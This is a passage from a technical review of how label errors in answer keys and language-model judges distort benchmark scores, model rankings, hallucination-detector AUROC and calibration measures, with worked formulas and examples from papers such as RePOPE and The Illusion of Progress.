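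Williams and colleagues also predicted such rates for three models by having each one continue users' conversations with an earlier model. The predictions correlated strongly with the rates measured in actual use. However, the same judge produced both sets of numbers, so any constant error would affect both, and the correlation doesn't show that the judge is accurate.

### Scores near the ceiling

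A very capable model makes few mistakes, so errors in the answer key can account for most of its marked failures. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong key, and a model answers 98% of both the sound and the faulty questions correctly. It gets 931 of the 950 sound questions right. It also answers 49 of the 50 faulty ones correctly, but each of those counts as a failure. If its one mistake on a faulty question doesn't happen to match the key, it scores 93.1%, and 49 of its 69 marked failures, or about 70%, are correct answers.

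A model with half as many mistakes would score about 94%. Its marked failures would drop by only 14%, so a developer could wrongly conclude that progress was slow.

A model that answered every question correctly would score 95% on this test, because 50 of the 1,000 answer keys are wrong. To score higher, a model has to give the same wrong answer as the key on some questions. A model that scores 97% must have matched at least 20 of the 50 wrong keys. Lucky guesses could explain one or two of those matches on a multiple-choice test, but a model that can answer correctly doesn't need to guess. The model more likely learned the key's mistakes, either from the test itself or from the source that misled the question's author.

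A model can pick up a labeller's habits in this way only if it has seen labels from the same process, as the ImageNet classifiers tested by Northcutt and colleagues had. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), which tests whether models can work out how a program's running time and memory use grow with its input, defends its ranking on the grounds that none of the models it compares had trained on its labels.

A model can also score above the ceiling because the ceiling was set too low. If auditors counted questions with two defensible answers as errors, a good model may match many of those keys without having learned them. Comparing models of similar strength on only the faulty questions helps to tell whether a model has learned the key, because one that has will match it there much more often than its peers do.

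### When rankings survive

The formula for the measured rate can also be written with Youden's index, J = q1 + q0 − 1:

p = (1 − q0) + J·θ

The measured rate is a fixed floor of false alarms plus a shrunken version of the true rate. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on systems A and B, the floor drops out of the comparison:

p(A) − p(B) = J·(θ(A) − θ(B))

As long as J is above zero, the better system scores higher on average, however much the judge overstates both rates. This is why so many corrected answer keys have changed every score but not the ranking. BigO(Bench) cites the example of HumanEval, a coding benchmark. Better unit tests cut its reported pass rates by up to 29%, and only nearly tied models changed places.

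Even if label errors preserve a ranking on average, they can reverse it in a single evaluation when the gap between models is small, because false alarms add noise. Suppose one model's true harmful rate is 1% and another's is 2%, and an evaluator collects 1,000 responses from each. With perfect labels, the more harmful model would look safer about one time in thirty. With the judge from the rare-harm example, J is 0.87, so the expected gap shrinks only from 1 percentage point to 0.87, but the more harmful model would look safer about one time in six. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, the evaluator would need about 2,300 responses per model with perfect labels and 8,500 with this judge.

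BigO(Bench) deliberately added errors to its own labels to test whether its model rankings would hold. The original labels come from a program that runs code and times it, and that program disagrees with human annotators on 16% of the time labels and 18% of the memory labels. For the task where models predict a given program's growth rate, the test changed up to 15% of the answer key, either at random, by moving each chosen label one step towards slower growth, or by moving each one step towards faster growth. On the running-time questions, every model's score fell by 11% to 14%, and at most two of 45 pairs of models changed order.

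An error in a shared answer key distorts a ranking less than its frequency suggests, because it affects all the models on the same question and largely cancels out when their scores are compared. In a simulation with separate random errors for each model, the gap between two models varied 1.8 to 3.0 times as much as with shared errors. Errors also cancel less when a judge grades every response separately, since its random mistakes fall on different questions for different models.

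One version of the experiment did change the ranking. When the team moved memory labels one step down, nine of 66 pairs of models changed order. Llama 4 Scout's score rose by 5%, while the other eleven models' scores fell. Before the change, 60% of Scout's wrong answers had been exactly one step too low, a larger share than for any other model, so the changed labels matched its most common mistake.

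### When errors differ between systems

If a judge's error rates depend on which system wrote the response, the floor no longer drops out. The table uses invented numbers.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True harmful rate | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Measured harmful rate | 5.9% | 4.7% |

Model A causes half as much harm as model B but gets a worse safety score. With 10,000 responses from each model, the false gap is about 3.5 standard errors, so an evaluator would report with great confidence that the safer model is the more harmful one. Even a specificity of 0.96 on model A would reverse the order. When harm is rare, a difference of one percentage point in the false-positive rate can outweigh a twofold difference in actual harm. Two different judges flagged Claude 2.1's unusually phrased safe answers as harmful,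 which suggests that such differences do occur.

### RePOPE

The best worked example of unequal error comes from POPE, a hallucination test for vision-language models, which take both images and text. The model has to say whether a certain object is in a photograph, and a "yes" for an absent object counts as a hallucination. The test uses 500 photographs from COCO, a large collection in which annotators marked every object from 80 classes. Each photograph comes with three questions whose answer should be "yes" and three whose answer should be "no". The absent objects are random, common in the collection, or "adversarial", meaning that they often appear alongside the objects in the photograph.

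For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people re-label all 500 photographs by consensus, and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong, compared with 1.7% of the "no" labels. The original annotators had marked a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli, and had overlooked people behind glass. Another 13.8% of the "yes" labels and 4.3% of the "no" labels were ambiguous, for example because it was unclear whether a teddy bear counts as a bear. Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions, and scored 17 models on the original and revised versions.

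After the correction, recall (also called sensitivity) rose for every model, while precision mostly fell. POPE's main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and the models' ranking by F1 changed greatly. The table gives percentages before and after the correction, averaged over the three kinds of question.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
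| InternVL2.5-26B | 87.1 → 84.8 | 93.5 → 99.0 | 90.1 → 91.3 | 1 → 10 |
| Ovis2-4B | 93.9 → 93.1 | 86.3 → 95.3 | 89.9 → 94.2 | 3 → 1 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 87.7 → 85.4 | 92.1 → 97.8 | 89.7 → 91.1 | 4 → 12 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 87.7 → 84.4 | 91.2 → 96.1 | 89.3 → 89.8 | 7 → 16 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 95.2 → 94.9 | 83.1 → 93.4 | 88.7 → 94.1 | 12 → 2 |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 96.8 → 96.0 | 79.7 → 90.1 | 87.4 → 92.9 | 14 → 4 |

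Across all 17 models, the rank correlation between the old and new F1 orders is almost zero. The models that fell in the ranking had answered "yes" readily. When a photograph showed a scooter but the answer key listed a motorcycle, a model that said there was a motorcycle got credit, and a more careful model that answered "no" lost a point. The old labels therefore rewarded the tendency that POPE is supposed to expose. After the correction, the number of hallucinations on questions about random absent objects nearly doubled for most models, for example from 60 to 111 for InternVL2.5-26B.

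The changes in rank make the effect look a little larger than it is. Twelve of the 17 models originally had F1 scores within 1.4 points of each other, so small changes in score could reorder them. Part of the change also comes from dropping the ambiguous questions, which outnumbered the wrong labels. The rankings by precision alone and by recall alone hardly moved, and on the adversarial questions the old and new F1 rankings still correlate at about 0.7. Still, InternVL2.5-78B went from 1.4 points behind InternVL2.5-26B to 2.8 points ahead.

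Label errors in the same photographs can also leave a ranking almost unchanged. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, re-annotated 5,000 COCO images and found 40% more objects, mostly small or partly hidden ones that the original annotators had skipped. These omissions seldom affect POPE, because a missed car makes a "no" label wrong only if no other car in the picture was marked. They matter more for object detectors, which have to locate every object. With the new labels, the best of six detectors dropped from 56.9 to 52.1 on the standard accuracy measure. It still ranked first, and the only changes in the ranking were two swaps between adjacent detectors.

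Penquitt and colleagues describe rankings as largely stable, but their results for KITTI, a set of street scenes, are an exception. Three detectors trained on KITTI's own labels had led with scores between 65 and 79, and all three fell to about 27 on the new labels. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, rose from 29 to 39 and moved from fourth place to first. The scores changed partly because the new labels include objects in areas that KITTI's rules excluded from scoring. The trained detectors had probably also learned which objects KITTI's annotators tended to leave out, which would have raised their scores on the old labels.

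## Do automatic correctness labels mislead tests of hallucination detectors?

Reference labels also determine which hallucination detectors look best. A developer might use a detector to hold back doubtful answers or send them to a person. For years researchers tested detectors with labels based on word overlap, which often marked correct answers wrong for being long. This made detectors that react to length look much better than they were. Language-model judges make fewer of these mistakes, but some of their remaining mistakes can still favour particular detectors.

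### How researchers test a detector

A model first answers questions that have reference answers, and the detector gives each answer an uncertainty score. A *correctness function*, which can be a formula or a judge, then compares each answer with its reference and labels it correct or incorrect. AUROC measures how often a random answer labelled incorrect has a higher uncertainty score than a random answer labelled correct.

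Most detectors estimate the model's uncertainty. The simplest multiplies the probabilities the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) in its answer, and flags the answer if the product is low. *Perplexity* uses the average per token instead. *Semantic entropy* samples several answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts errors from the model's internal activations. Most probes need correctness labels for training as well as testing.

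*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) surveys 67 papers published from 2020 to 2026 on uncertainty in generated text. Of these, 61 used an automatic correctness function, and only 14 of those checked it against human judgement.

### How ROUGE-L labels an answer

ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap designed for summaries, became a common correctness function. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both the answer and the reference in the same order, with gaps allowed. The usual version, ROUGE-L F1, is

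F1 = 2 × matching words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

Researchers often set the threshold for a correct answer at 0.3 or 0.5.

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The reference answer is "1813", and the model answered "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." Only one word matches, so the score is 2 / (12 + 1), or 0.15, and the answer counts as a hallucination. With a one-word reference and a threshold of 0.3, no answer longer than five words can pass.

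The scoring also marks some wrong answers as correct. For a question about how many episodes a television season had, the reference is "24 episodes" and the model answered "23 episodes". One of the two words matches, so the answer scores 0.5 and passes the 0.3 threshold.

A variant called ROUGE-L recall divides the number of matching words by the length of the reference answer alone, so extra words don't lower the score. But a model can then pass by listing several guesses, as long as one is right.

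### Errors that are independent of the detector

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) works out how wrong labels affect AUROC. The first case assumes that labelling errors are independent of the detector, meaning that among truly correct answers, the detector's scores follow the same distribution whether the correctness function labelled the answers rightly or wrongly. The same is assumed for truly incorrect answers.

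Let A be the detector's true AUROC, P the share of "correct" labels that are right (precision), and N the share of "incorrect" labels that are right (negative predictive value). Measured AUROC compares a random answer labelled "correct" with a random answer labelled "incorrect". Either label can be right or wrong, which gives four cases, shown here for A = 0.80, P = 0.9 and N = 0.8.

| Answer labelled correct is really | Answer labelled incorrect is really | How often | Chance that the detector agrees with the labels |
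| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | Incorrect | P·N = 0.72 | A = 0.80 |
| Correct | Correct | P·(1 − N) = 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | (1 − P)·N = 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Incorrect | Correct | (1 − P)·(1 − N) = 0.02 | 1 − A = 0.20 |

When both answers have the same true label, the detector can only agree with the labels by chance. When both labels are wrong, a good detector usually disagrees with them. Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives a measured AUROC of 0.71. In general,

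measured AUROC − 0.5 = (P + N − 1) × (A − 0.5)

In the example, the factor is 0.7, so the detector's lead over guessing shrinks from 0.30 to 0.21. The factor is the same for every detector tested on the same answers, so the better detector still scores higher on average as long as P + N is more than 1.

The paper's wording can mislead in two places. The appendix calls P the "TPR", which normally means sensitivity, but putting sensitivity and specificity into the formula generally gives the wrong factor. The main text also describes the measured AUROC as "unbiased", but the appendix correctly shows that it moves towards 0.5, so only the order of the detectors is reliable.

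*On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) gave an equivalent formula earlier, for training classifiers. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) derives the special case where half the answers are correct and a share e/N of the labels flips at random. AUROC then changes by about (e/N) × |2A − 1|, where N is that paper's symbol for the number of answers. This agrees with the formula above.

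P and N depend on how often the model is right, so the same judge can lower scores by different amounts on different tests. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, and a detector has a true AUROC of 0.80. If the model answers half the questions correctly, the measured AUROC is 0.77. If it answers only 10% correctly, P drops to 0.68 and the measured AUROC to 0.70. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the detector works worse on hard questions.

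### Errors that share a cause with the detector

In Santilli and colleagues' second case, some property of the answer affects both the detector's score and the correctness function's mistakes. If the correctness function tends to mark confident wrong answers as correct, or uncertain right answers as incorrect, the detector's measured AUROC is too high. It is too low if the function instead tends to mark uncertain wrong answers as correct, or confident right answers as incorrect.

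Automatic correctness labels can mislead tests of hallucination detectors when both the labels and the detector's scores depend on answer length. A detector that multiplies token probabilities gives longer answers higher uncertainty, because every extra token multiplies the product by a number below 1. ROUGE-L F1 also marks long answers wrong. When a correct answer is long, the detector flags it, ROUGE-L labels it a hallucination, and the test counts the flag as a correct detection.

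An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A model gives 500 short and 500 long answers, and 60% of each are correct. The correctness function labels the short answers perfectly but marks every long answer incorrect. One detector simply flags every long answer as incorrect. Its true AUROC is 0.50, because length is unrelated to correctness here, but its measured AUROC is 0.86. Another detector has a true AUROC of 0.80 and scores unrelated to length, but its measured AUROC is only 0.67.

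Santilli and colleagues tested for this effect with eight detection methods, seven correctness functions, four question sets and four models with about 7 billion parameters each. They asked the models to answer in one brief but complete sentence, which makes the answers longer than typical reference answers. The ranking of the detectors changed with the correctness function. Counting the tokens or characters in an answer was competitive with real detectors when the correctness labels came from word overlap or from *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers meant to capture a text's meaning. The same length counts came last when the labels came from language-model judges.

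To check which labels were reliable, the team collected four human judgements on each of 450 answers. Of the automatic labelling functions, a prompted Qwen2.5-72B and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to compare texts, agreed best with people. ROUGE-L recall came next, when the team required the whole reference to match. The other functions depended heavily on the threshold, and a poor threshold could give nearly every answer the same label.

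This check is narrow. All 450 answers came from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family as the prompted judge. The annotators were also told to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge. Their agreement with the judge therefore shows that the judge compares answers with references well, but not that the references are correct.

### The Illusion of Progress

Janiak and colleagues measured the effect on detectors that other researchers had published. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three question sets, TriviaQA, SQuAD and NQ-Open, which comes from real Google searches. They labelled each answer twice, once with ROUGE-L F1 at a threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge.

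The table shows each detector's AUROC for Mistral on NQ-Open. LN-entropy measures uncertainty over several sampled answers, adjusted for length. Eigenscore, eRank and LogDet measure how varied the model's internal activations are. The last column shows how far each AUROC exceeds 0.5, the score for guessing, under the judge's labels, as a share of the same margin under ROUGE-L.

| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | Judge labels | Lead that remains |
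| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 | 31% |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 42% |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 45% |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 24% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 68% |
| LN-entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 | 67% |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 | 6% |

When ROUGE-L scores determine which answers are labeled correct, counting the words in an answer beats every published detector in the table. With the judge's labels, word count falls to fifth and semantic entropy rises from fifth to first.

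Janiak and colleagues describe the fall in Perplexity's score from 0.852 to 0.584 as a drop of 45.9%, but they divided the difference by the lower score. The drop is about 31% of the original score. Neither percentage means much, because random guessing scores 0.5 rather than 0. Perplexity lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

The last column also lets us test whether labelling errors are related to the detectors' scores, without trusting either set of labels. If both labellers' errors were independent of the scores, each labeller's errors would shrink every detector's lead by the same factor, so every detector would keep the same share of its lead. The actual shares range from 6% to 68%, which is far too wide a spread to explain by chance with 3,610 questions, so at least one labeller's errors must be related to the scores.

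ROUGE-L seems the most likely source of error. It marked only 7.8% of these answers correct, compared with 39.0% for the judge, so it rejected at least four fifths of the answers that the judge accepted.

Janiak and colleagues also had three people assess 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers. By those human labels, only 40% of the answers that ROUGE-L called hallucinations were hallucinations, compared with 74% of those the judge called hallucinations. But the team had picked answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so 40% is not an estimate for all answers. If the judge's labels are taken as true, the accuracy figures above imply that the share for the full set is between 58% and 66%. The sample must also have included some answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge agreed, because each reportedly caught 95.7% of the real hallucinations, which would be impossible if they always disagreed.

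The paper's conclusion that performance drops steeply "across all methods" is too strong. In the main comparison of six detectors, two models and three sets of questions, measured performance rose in eight of 36 cases when the judge replaced ROUGE-L. On Llama, LN-entropy improved on all three sets, and semantic entropy rose from 0.769 to 0.832 on TriviaQA. The theory predicts such increases when a detector's scores are unrelated to ROUGE-L's mistakes, or when those mistakes had lowered its measured performance.

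The Perplexity result also needs caution because the team may have reversed a detector's direction wherever that gave a higher score, which someone using the detector on unlabelled answers could not do. Longer Mistral answers tended to have *lower* perplexity (a correlation of −0.42), so treating high perplexity as a warning sign should have produced a poor score under ROUGE-L. Yet none of the AUROC values in the paper is below 0.5, although many are close to it.

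The gap between the two kinds of label narrowed when the prompt included five examples of short answers. Llama's accuracy on NQ-Open was then 28.1% by ROUGE-L and 29.2% by the judge, compared with 24.2% and 43.2% without examples. Switching from ROUGE-L to the judge's labels lowered Eigenscore's average AUROC only from 0.761 to 0.746. Detection scores on Mistral still dropped considerably, so prompting for short answers does not reliably fix the problem.

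Length remained a useful signal under the judge's labels. With example answers in the prompt, the average length of several sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713 on Mistral, behind semantic entropy at 0.732 but ahead of the other published detectors. Models may write longer answers when they are wrong. The judge may also mark long answers wrong more often, although Santilli and colleagues saw no sign of this in their 450 answers. In either case, a detector must outperform answer length to show that it measures anything more.

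### Answers in the prompt

Better correctness labels don't help if a detector can infer the label from how researchers built the test. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) ran 22 detection methods on six datasets. They report that in four of these, the prompt contains both a correct answer and a hallucinated one instead of having the model write its own, so differences in wording can reveal which is which.

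To measure this, they built a baseline that only compares the wording of answers, without access to the model's probabilities or activations. It reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, one of the four datasets. This is weaker evidence of a problem than it seems, because the baseline uses the reference answer, which a detector in ordinary use would not have. Most of the published detectors they tested scored close to 0.5 on HaluEval, so those detectors evidently did not exploit the wording.

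Their own probe provides stronger evidence. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval in the original format but 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers. The probe had apparently learned to recognise the dataset's prepared hallucinations, which is little help in detecting the ones a model generates itself.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that probes trained on labels still work on freely written answers, while most other detectors barely beat guessing. Inconsistencies in the paper make this conclusion hard to assess. On RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on retrieved documents, the text says every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57, but the results table includes scores of 0.39 and 0.78. On HaluBench, the other dataset of free answers, the wording baseline scores about 0.50 in a figure and 0.77 in the table. The paper also places TruthfulQA both inside and outside the free-answer category.

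The best-performing probes also did well only where a program had supplied the labels. SAPLMA, a probe from 2023, scored 0.91 on HaluBench, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu say an automated judge labelled, and 0.46 on RAGTruth, which experts labelled. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, also tested SAPLMA on RAGTruth, but with labels from GPT-4o-mini, and it scored 0.70 to 0.78 on four models. SAPLMA may have scored higher there because it learned which answers the judge would reject, including some correct ones, or because the two studies used different models and answers. Human labels for a sample of Li and colleagues' answers would help to decide between these explanations.

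### Do model judges solve the problem?

Many researchers have already switched from string matching to language-model judges. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* lists these judges as the most common correctness function, used in 26 of its 67 papers. Some papers give reasons for dropping string matching. *DRIFT* (2026), for example, notes that a model may mention the right answer while reasoning and then settle on a different one. A search for the right string would mark that response correct.

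OpenHalDet, a large benchmark, uses GPT-4o-mini to label answers from 17 datasets, including programming problems that come with unit tests. The model receives the question, the acceptable answers and, where available, some known wrong ones, then labels each answer "correct", "hallucination" or "abstention". Li and colleagues say these labels are not human-certified. They drop abstentions from the scores, whereas Janiak and colleagues count refusals as hallucinations. This choice can affect a large share of answers. In one of Janiak and colleagues' tests, Llama refused 924 of 4,150 SQuAD questions.

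Small checks of model judges have been encouraging. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that a person disagreed with the judge on fewer than 6% of 100 answers. Two different judges also gave identical scores in 93 of 100 cases, but this is weaker evidence because judges can share mistakes. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) checked 100 outputs and found one judging error, on a long paraphrased answer. ROUGE-L also gets this kind of answer wrong, but one case is too few to show that model judges share the weakness.

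Even a 5% labeling error rate can cause a large bias. Suppose a test has 1,000 answers, half of them correct, and the judge mislabels 25 in each half. If the errors are independent of the scores from a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80, its measured AUROC is 0.77. The measured AUROC falls to about 0.70 if the errors are all on the answers where the detector was most clearly right, and rises to about 0.90 if they are all on those where it was most clearly wrong. Real errors will rarely be this concentrated, but much weaker correlations could change the ranking of detectors that are only a few points apart.

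*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tests this directly by comparing detectors' scores on clean labels with their scores on several kinds of noisy label. Randomly flipped labels made the detectors look worse than they were, as the formula predicts, but labels produced by language models made detectors that also rely on language models look better than they were. The paper suggests that this is because the labelling models make mistakes on borderline answers, which are also hard for the detectors, whereas random flips mostly corrupt the labels of easy ones.

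A hallucination detector and the judge that labels answers as right or wrong can share mistakes. Santilli and colleagues warn that using the same language model in both would probably inflate the detector's score. They also suggest that vocabulary or writing style might affect both a judge and a detector based on the model's stated confidence. Semantic entropy has a similar weakness, because it uses a language model to decide which sampled answers mean the same thing. If that model and the judge both miss an unusual paraphrase, the detector gives a high uncertainty score and the judge marks the answer wrong, so their results appear to confirm each other.

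Wrong or incomplete reference answers can have the same effect even if the judge compares texts perfectly. SimpleQA's question about John Lennon's Rolls-Royce had two right answers, 2014 and 2015. A model that has learned both might alternate between them, and semantic entropy would count this as uncertainty. Whenever the model gave the year missing from the reference, the judge would mark the answer wrong, and the detector's flag would be scored as correct even though the answer was true.

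*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) examined how often judges reject answers that differ from the reference but are not false. On 900 human-labelled answers, automatic labellers agreed with a human annotator much less than two humans agreed with each other. Judges told to check faithfulness to the reference mostly erred by calling acceptable answers hallucinations. Most judges showed much less of this bias when told to look for contradictions or untrue claims instead. Using a more capable model was not enough by itself.

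As an easy precaution, *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) labels its detector's training answers with Qwen2.5-32B and the test answers with Llama-3.1-70B, so that the detector gains less from learning one judge's biases. Mistakes that both judges make can still inflate the detector's score. Computer-generated questions with known answers avoid judging errors altogether, but they cover only tasks for which a program can write the questions and check the answers.

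For ordinary questions, researchers can have people check a random sample of answers against the facts. They can then test whether the detector gives higher uncertainty scores to answers the judge rejected than to those it accepted, first among the answers people marked correct and then among those they marked wrong. A few hundred answers may be too few, because a judge that is wrong 5% of the time makes only about ten errors in a sample of 200.

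## How do label errors distort measured calibration?

Measuring calibration requires two inputs for each answer: the model's confidence and a label for whether the answer is right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, urge researchers to report calibration routinely, since most benchmarks already supply both. But any errors in the labels also affect the calibration figure. A few per cent of wrong labels can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident or hide real miscalibration.

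### One confidence bin

Take all the answers to which a model gives 95% confidence, and suppose that 95% of them are right. The model is perfectly calibrated on these answers. Now suppose that each correctness label flips with probability e, whether the answer is right or wrong. If the true accuracy in the bin is m, the earlier formula for a measured rate, with sensitivity and specificity both equal to 1 − e, becomes

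measured accuracy = (1 − 2e)m + e

If 5% of binary labels are flipped at random, a model that states 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time has a measured accuracy of 90.5%, so it looks overconfident by 4.5 points. A model that is equally accurate but states 90.5% confidence looks perfectly calibrated, even though it is underconfident by 4.5 points.

Random label flips pull the measured accuracy of every confidence bin towards 50%, so they make a model look overconfident on high-confidence answers and underconfident on low-confidence ones. For example, if a model states 20% confidence and is right 20% of the time, flipping 5% of the labels raises its measured accuracy to 23%.

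A wrong key to an open question has a different effect, because it rejects nearly every right answer but seldom credits a wrong one. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, gives the general formula for a classifier that chooses among k classes, when a share e of the labels change at random to one of the other classes:

measured accuracy = (1 − e)m + e(1 − m)/(k − 1)

With two classes, this is the formula for flips. With many classes, the last term is close to zero, which leaves about (1 − e)m. The table compares the two cases for a perfectly calibrated model and e = 5%.

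| Stated confidence and true accuracy | Measured accuracy, random flips | Measured accuracy, wrong keys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 90.5% | 90.3% |
| 80% | 77.0% | 76.0% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 47.5% |
| 20% | 23.0% | 19.0% |

Wrong answer keys make a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident in every confidence bin. Its measured expected calibration error (ECE) equals the fraction of keys that are wrong times its true accuracy. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a model that is right 80% of the time has a measured ECE of 4 percentage points, and adding more questions with the same error rate doesn't reduce it.

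Label errors can reverse a calibration comparison between two models. Suppose both models give the same answers, 90% of them right. One always states 90% confidence and the other 86%, so their true ECEs are 0 and 4 points. If 5% of the answer keys are wrong, both models have a measured accuracy of 85.5%. Their measured ECEs are then 4.5 and 0.5 points, so the underconfident model looks much better calibrated.

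*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows that the marking rule can matter for real language models. The study compared the confidence a model states in words with the probability it assigns to the tokens of its answer, using five open models and four question sets. The token probabilities depended heavily on the preceding text. After a bare question, they averaged 0.15 and were below the model's accuracy in 18 of 20 settings. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, they averaged 0.73 and were above its accuracy in all 20.

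Kim and Kang also switched from a lenient marking rule to exact match, which rejects some right answers because of their wording. They report that choices such as the marking rule changed the difference between stated and token confidence, in some settings enough to change which of the two looked better. In a single bin, ECE is the gap between average confidence and measured accuracy, and stricter marking lowers measured accuracy. If both kinds of confidence are too high, stricter marking raises both ECEs by a similar amount and barely changes their difference. If one is too high and the other too low, the first ECE rises while the second falls, which can change which looks better.

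### Recalibrating a model on wrong labels

Developers also use correctness labels to repair a model's calibration. The most common method, *temperature scaling*, divides the model's raw scores for the possible answers by a number T before converting them into probabilities. A T above 1 makes the model less confident. Developers choose the T that best fits a set of labelled examples, so they will choose a T that is too high if wrong labels make the model look overconfident.

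Penso changed 20% of the labels used for temperature scaling on medical images, then measured calibration on clean labels. One network for reading chest X-rays started with a calibration error of 1.9%, measured with a variant of ECE whose bins each hold the same number of images. Temperature scaling on the noisy labels raised the error to 11.9%, whereas clean labels would have lowered it to 1.5%. The chosen temperature rose linearly with the share of wrong labels.

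Accuracy is a poor indicator of how much label noise has harmed calibration. In another of Penso's experiments, the training labels were noisy as well. With 20% noise, the accuracy of a network that classifies skin lesions fell by only about one point, to 89.8%. Temperature scaling on equally noisy labels then raised its calibration error from 4.8% to 19.1%.

ECE can also miss the effect of label errors, because it ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports on a classifier whose average confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy with clean labels. When 10% of the labels were wrong in both training and temperature fitting, its average confidence was 4.6 points below its accuracy, yet ECE only fell from 7.0% to 6.4%. At 20% noise, the classifier was underconfident by 12.3 points and ECE rose to 13.1%. Each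 noise level had only one run, and the experiment can't separate the effect of noisy training from that of noisy temperature fitting. Still, the result is a good reason to report average confidence minus accuracy alongside ECE.

Label errors also distort the confidence thresholds that some systems use to withhold doubtful claims. *IntroConformal* (2026) uses labelled claims to set this threshold for a model that describes images, aiming to keep the risk of false statements below 10%. With clean labels, the system abstained 25% of the time. Flipping 5% of the labels raised abstention to 53.5%, and flipping 15% raised it to 77.1%. The true risk fell from 5.4% to under 0.1%, well within the limit, but the system became far less useful. Random flips raised the threshold because they made too many claims look false. If the errors mostly marked false claims as true, the threshold would be too low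 and the risk could exceed 10%.

### Correcting ECE for known error rates

If an evaluator knows how often the labels are wrong, the single-bin formula can be run backwards. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, turn this into a corrected ECE for yes-or-no labels. Let a be the chance that a labeller marks a truly negative item positive, and b the chance that it marks a truly positive item positive. In the terms used earlier, a is 1 − q0, b is q1, and b − a is Youden's index J. The measured accuracy in a bin is a + (b − a)m, so the method replaces each label A, which is 1 or 0, with the corrected label

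(A − a) / (b − a)

For the earlier judge, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the correction changes a positive label to 1.12 and a negative one to −0.06. Neither value makes sense for a single answer, but the corrected labels average exactly 1 over truly positive items and 0 over truly negative ones. Their average in a bin therefore estimates the true accuracy there, without anyone having to identify which labels are wrong. The corrected ECE compares that average with the model's confidence in each bin.

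All of this assumes that, among truly positive items and separately among truly negative items, the labeller's error rate does not vary with the model's confidence score.

Hanada and Futami estimate a and b from the pattern of agreement between several annotators, without any true labels. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − η, the corrected ECE differs from the true one by no more than

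L·h + B·√(2(M ln 2 + ln(2/η))/n) + d

The first term is the error from binning, where h is the width of the widest bin and L limits how fast the gap between accuracy and confidence can change as confidence changes. Wide bins can hide calibration errors that cancel out. Suppose a model states 25% confidence on half its answers and 75% on the other half, and is right half the time in both groups. A single bin covering all the answers would give an ECE of zero, even though confidence differs from accuracy by 25 points in each group.

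The second term is the sampling error for n answers in M bins. With a single labeller, B is 1/(b − a), so a weak labeller makes the estimate noisier. The last term, d, comes from mistakes in the estimated error rates. With a single labeller, d is the larger of the errors in a and b, divided by b − a.

With 10 bins, 10,000 answers, a J of 0.85 and η = 5%, the sampling term is 5.4 points. If the estimate of a or b is off by 2 points, d adds another 2.4 points. These are worst cases, and typical errors are much smaller. Hanada and Futami point out that the formula doesn't give a usable confidence interval, because d depends on the unknown true error rates.

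The corrected ECE also tends to be too high for well-calibrated models. ECE counts every gap between confidence and accuracy as positive, so random errors in different bins add up instead of cancelling, and the correction magnifies them. In a simulation with 4,000 test items, Hanada and Futami knew the true probability of a positive label at each confidence score, so they could calculate a reference ECE. For a badly calibrated model, the corrected ECE was 11.5 points and the reference was 11.4. After three different recalibrations, the reference values were 0.6, 1.0 and 1.6 points, but the corrected values were 2.3, 2.2 and 2.2. At that sample size, the method could detect serious miscalibration but couldn't rank well-calibrated models.

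### Does the correction help in practice?

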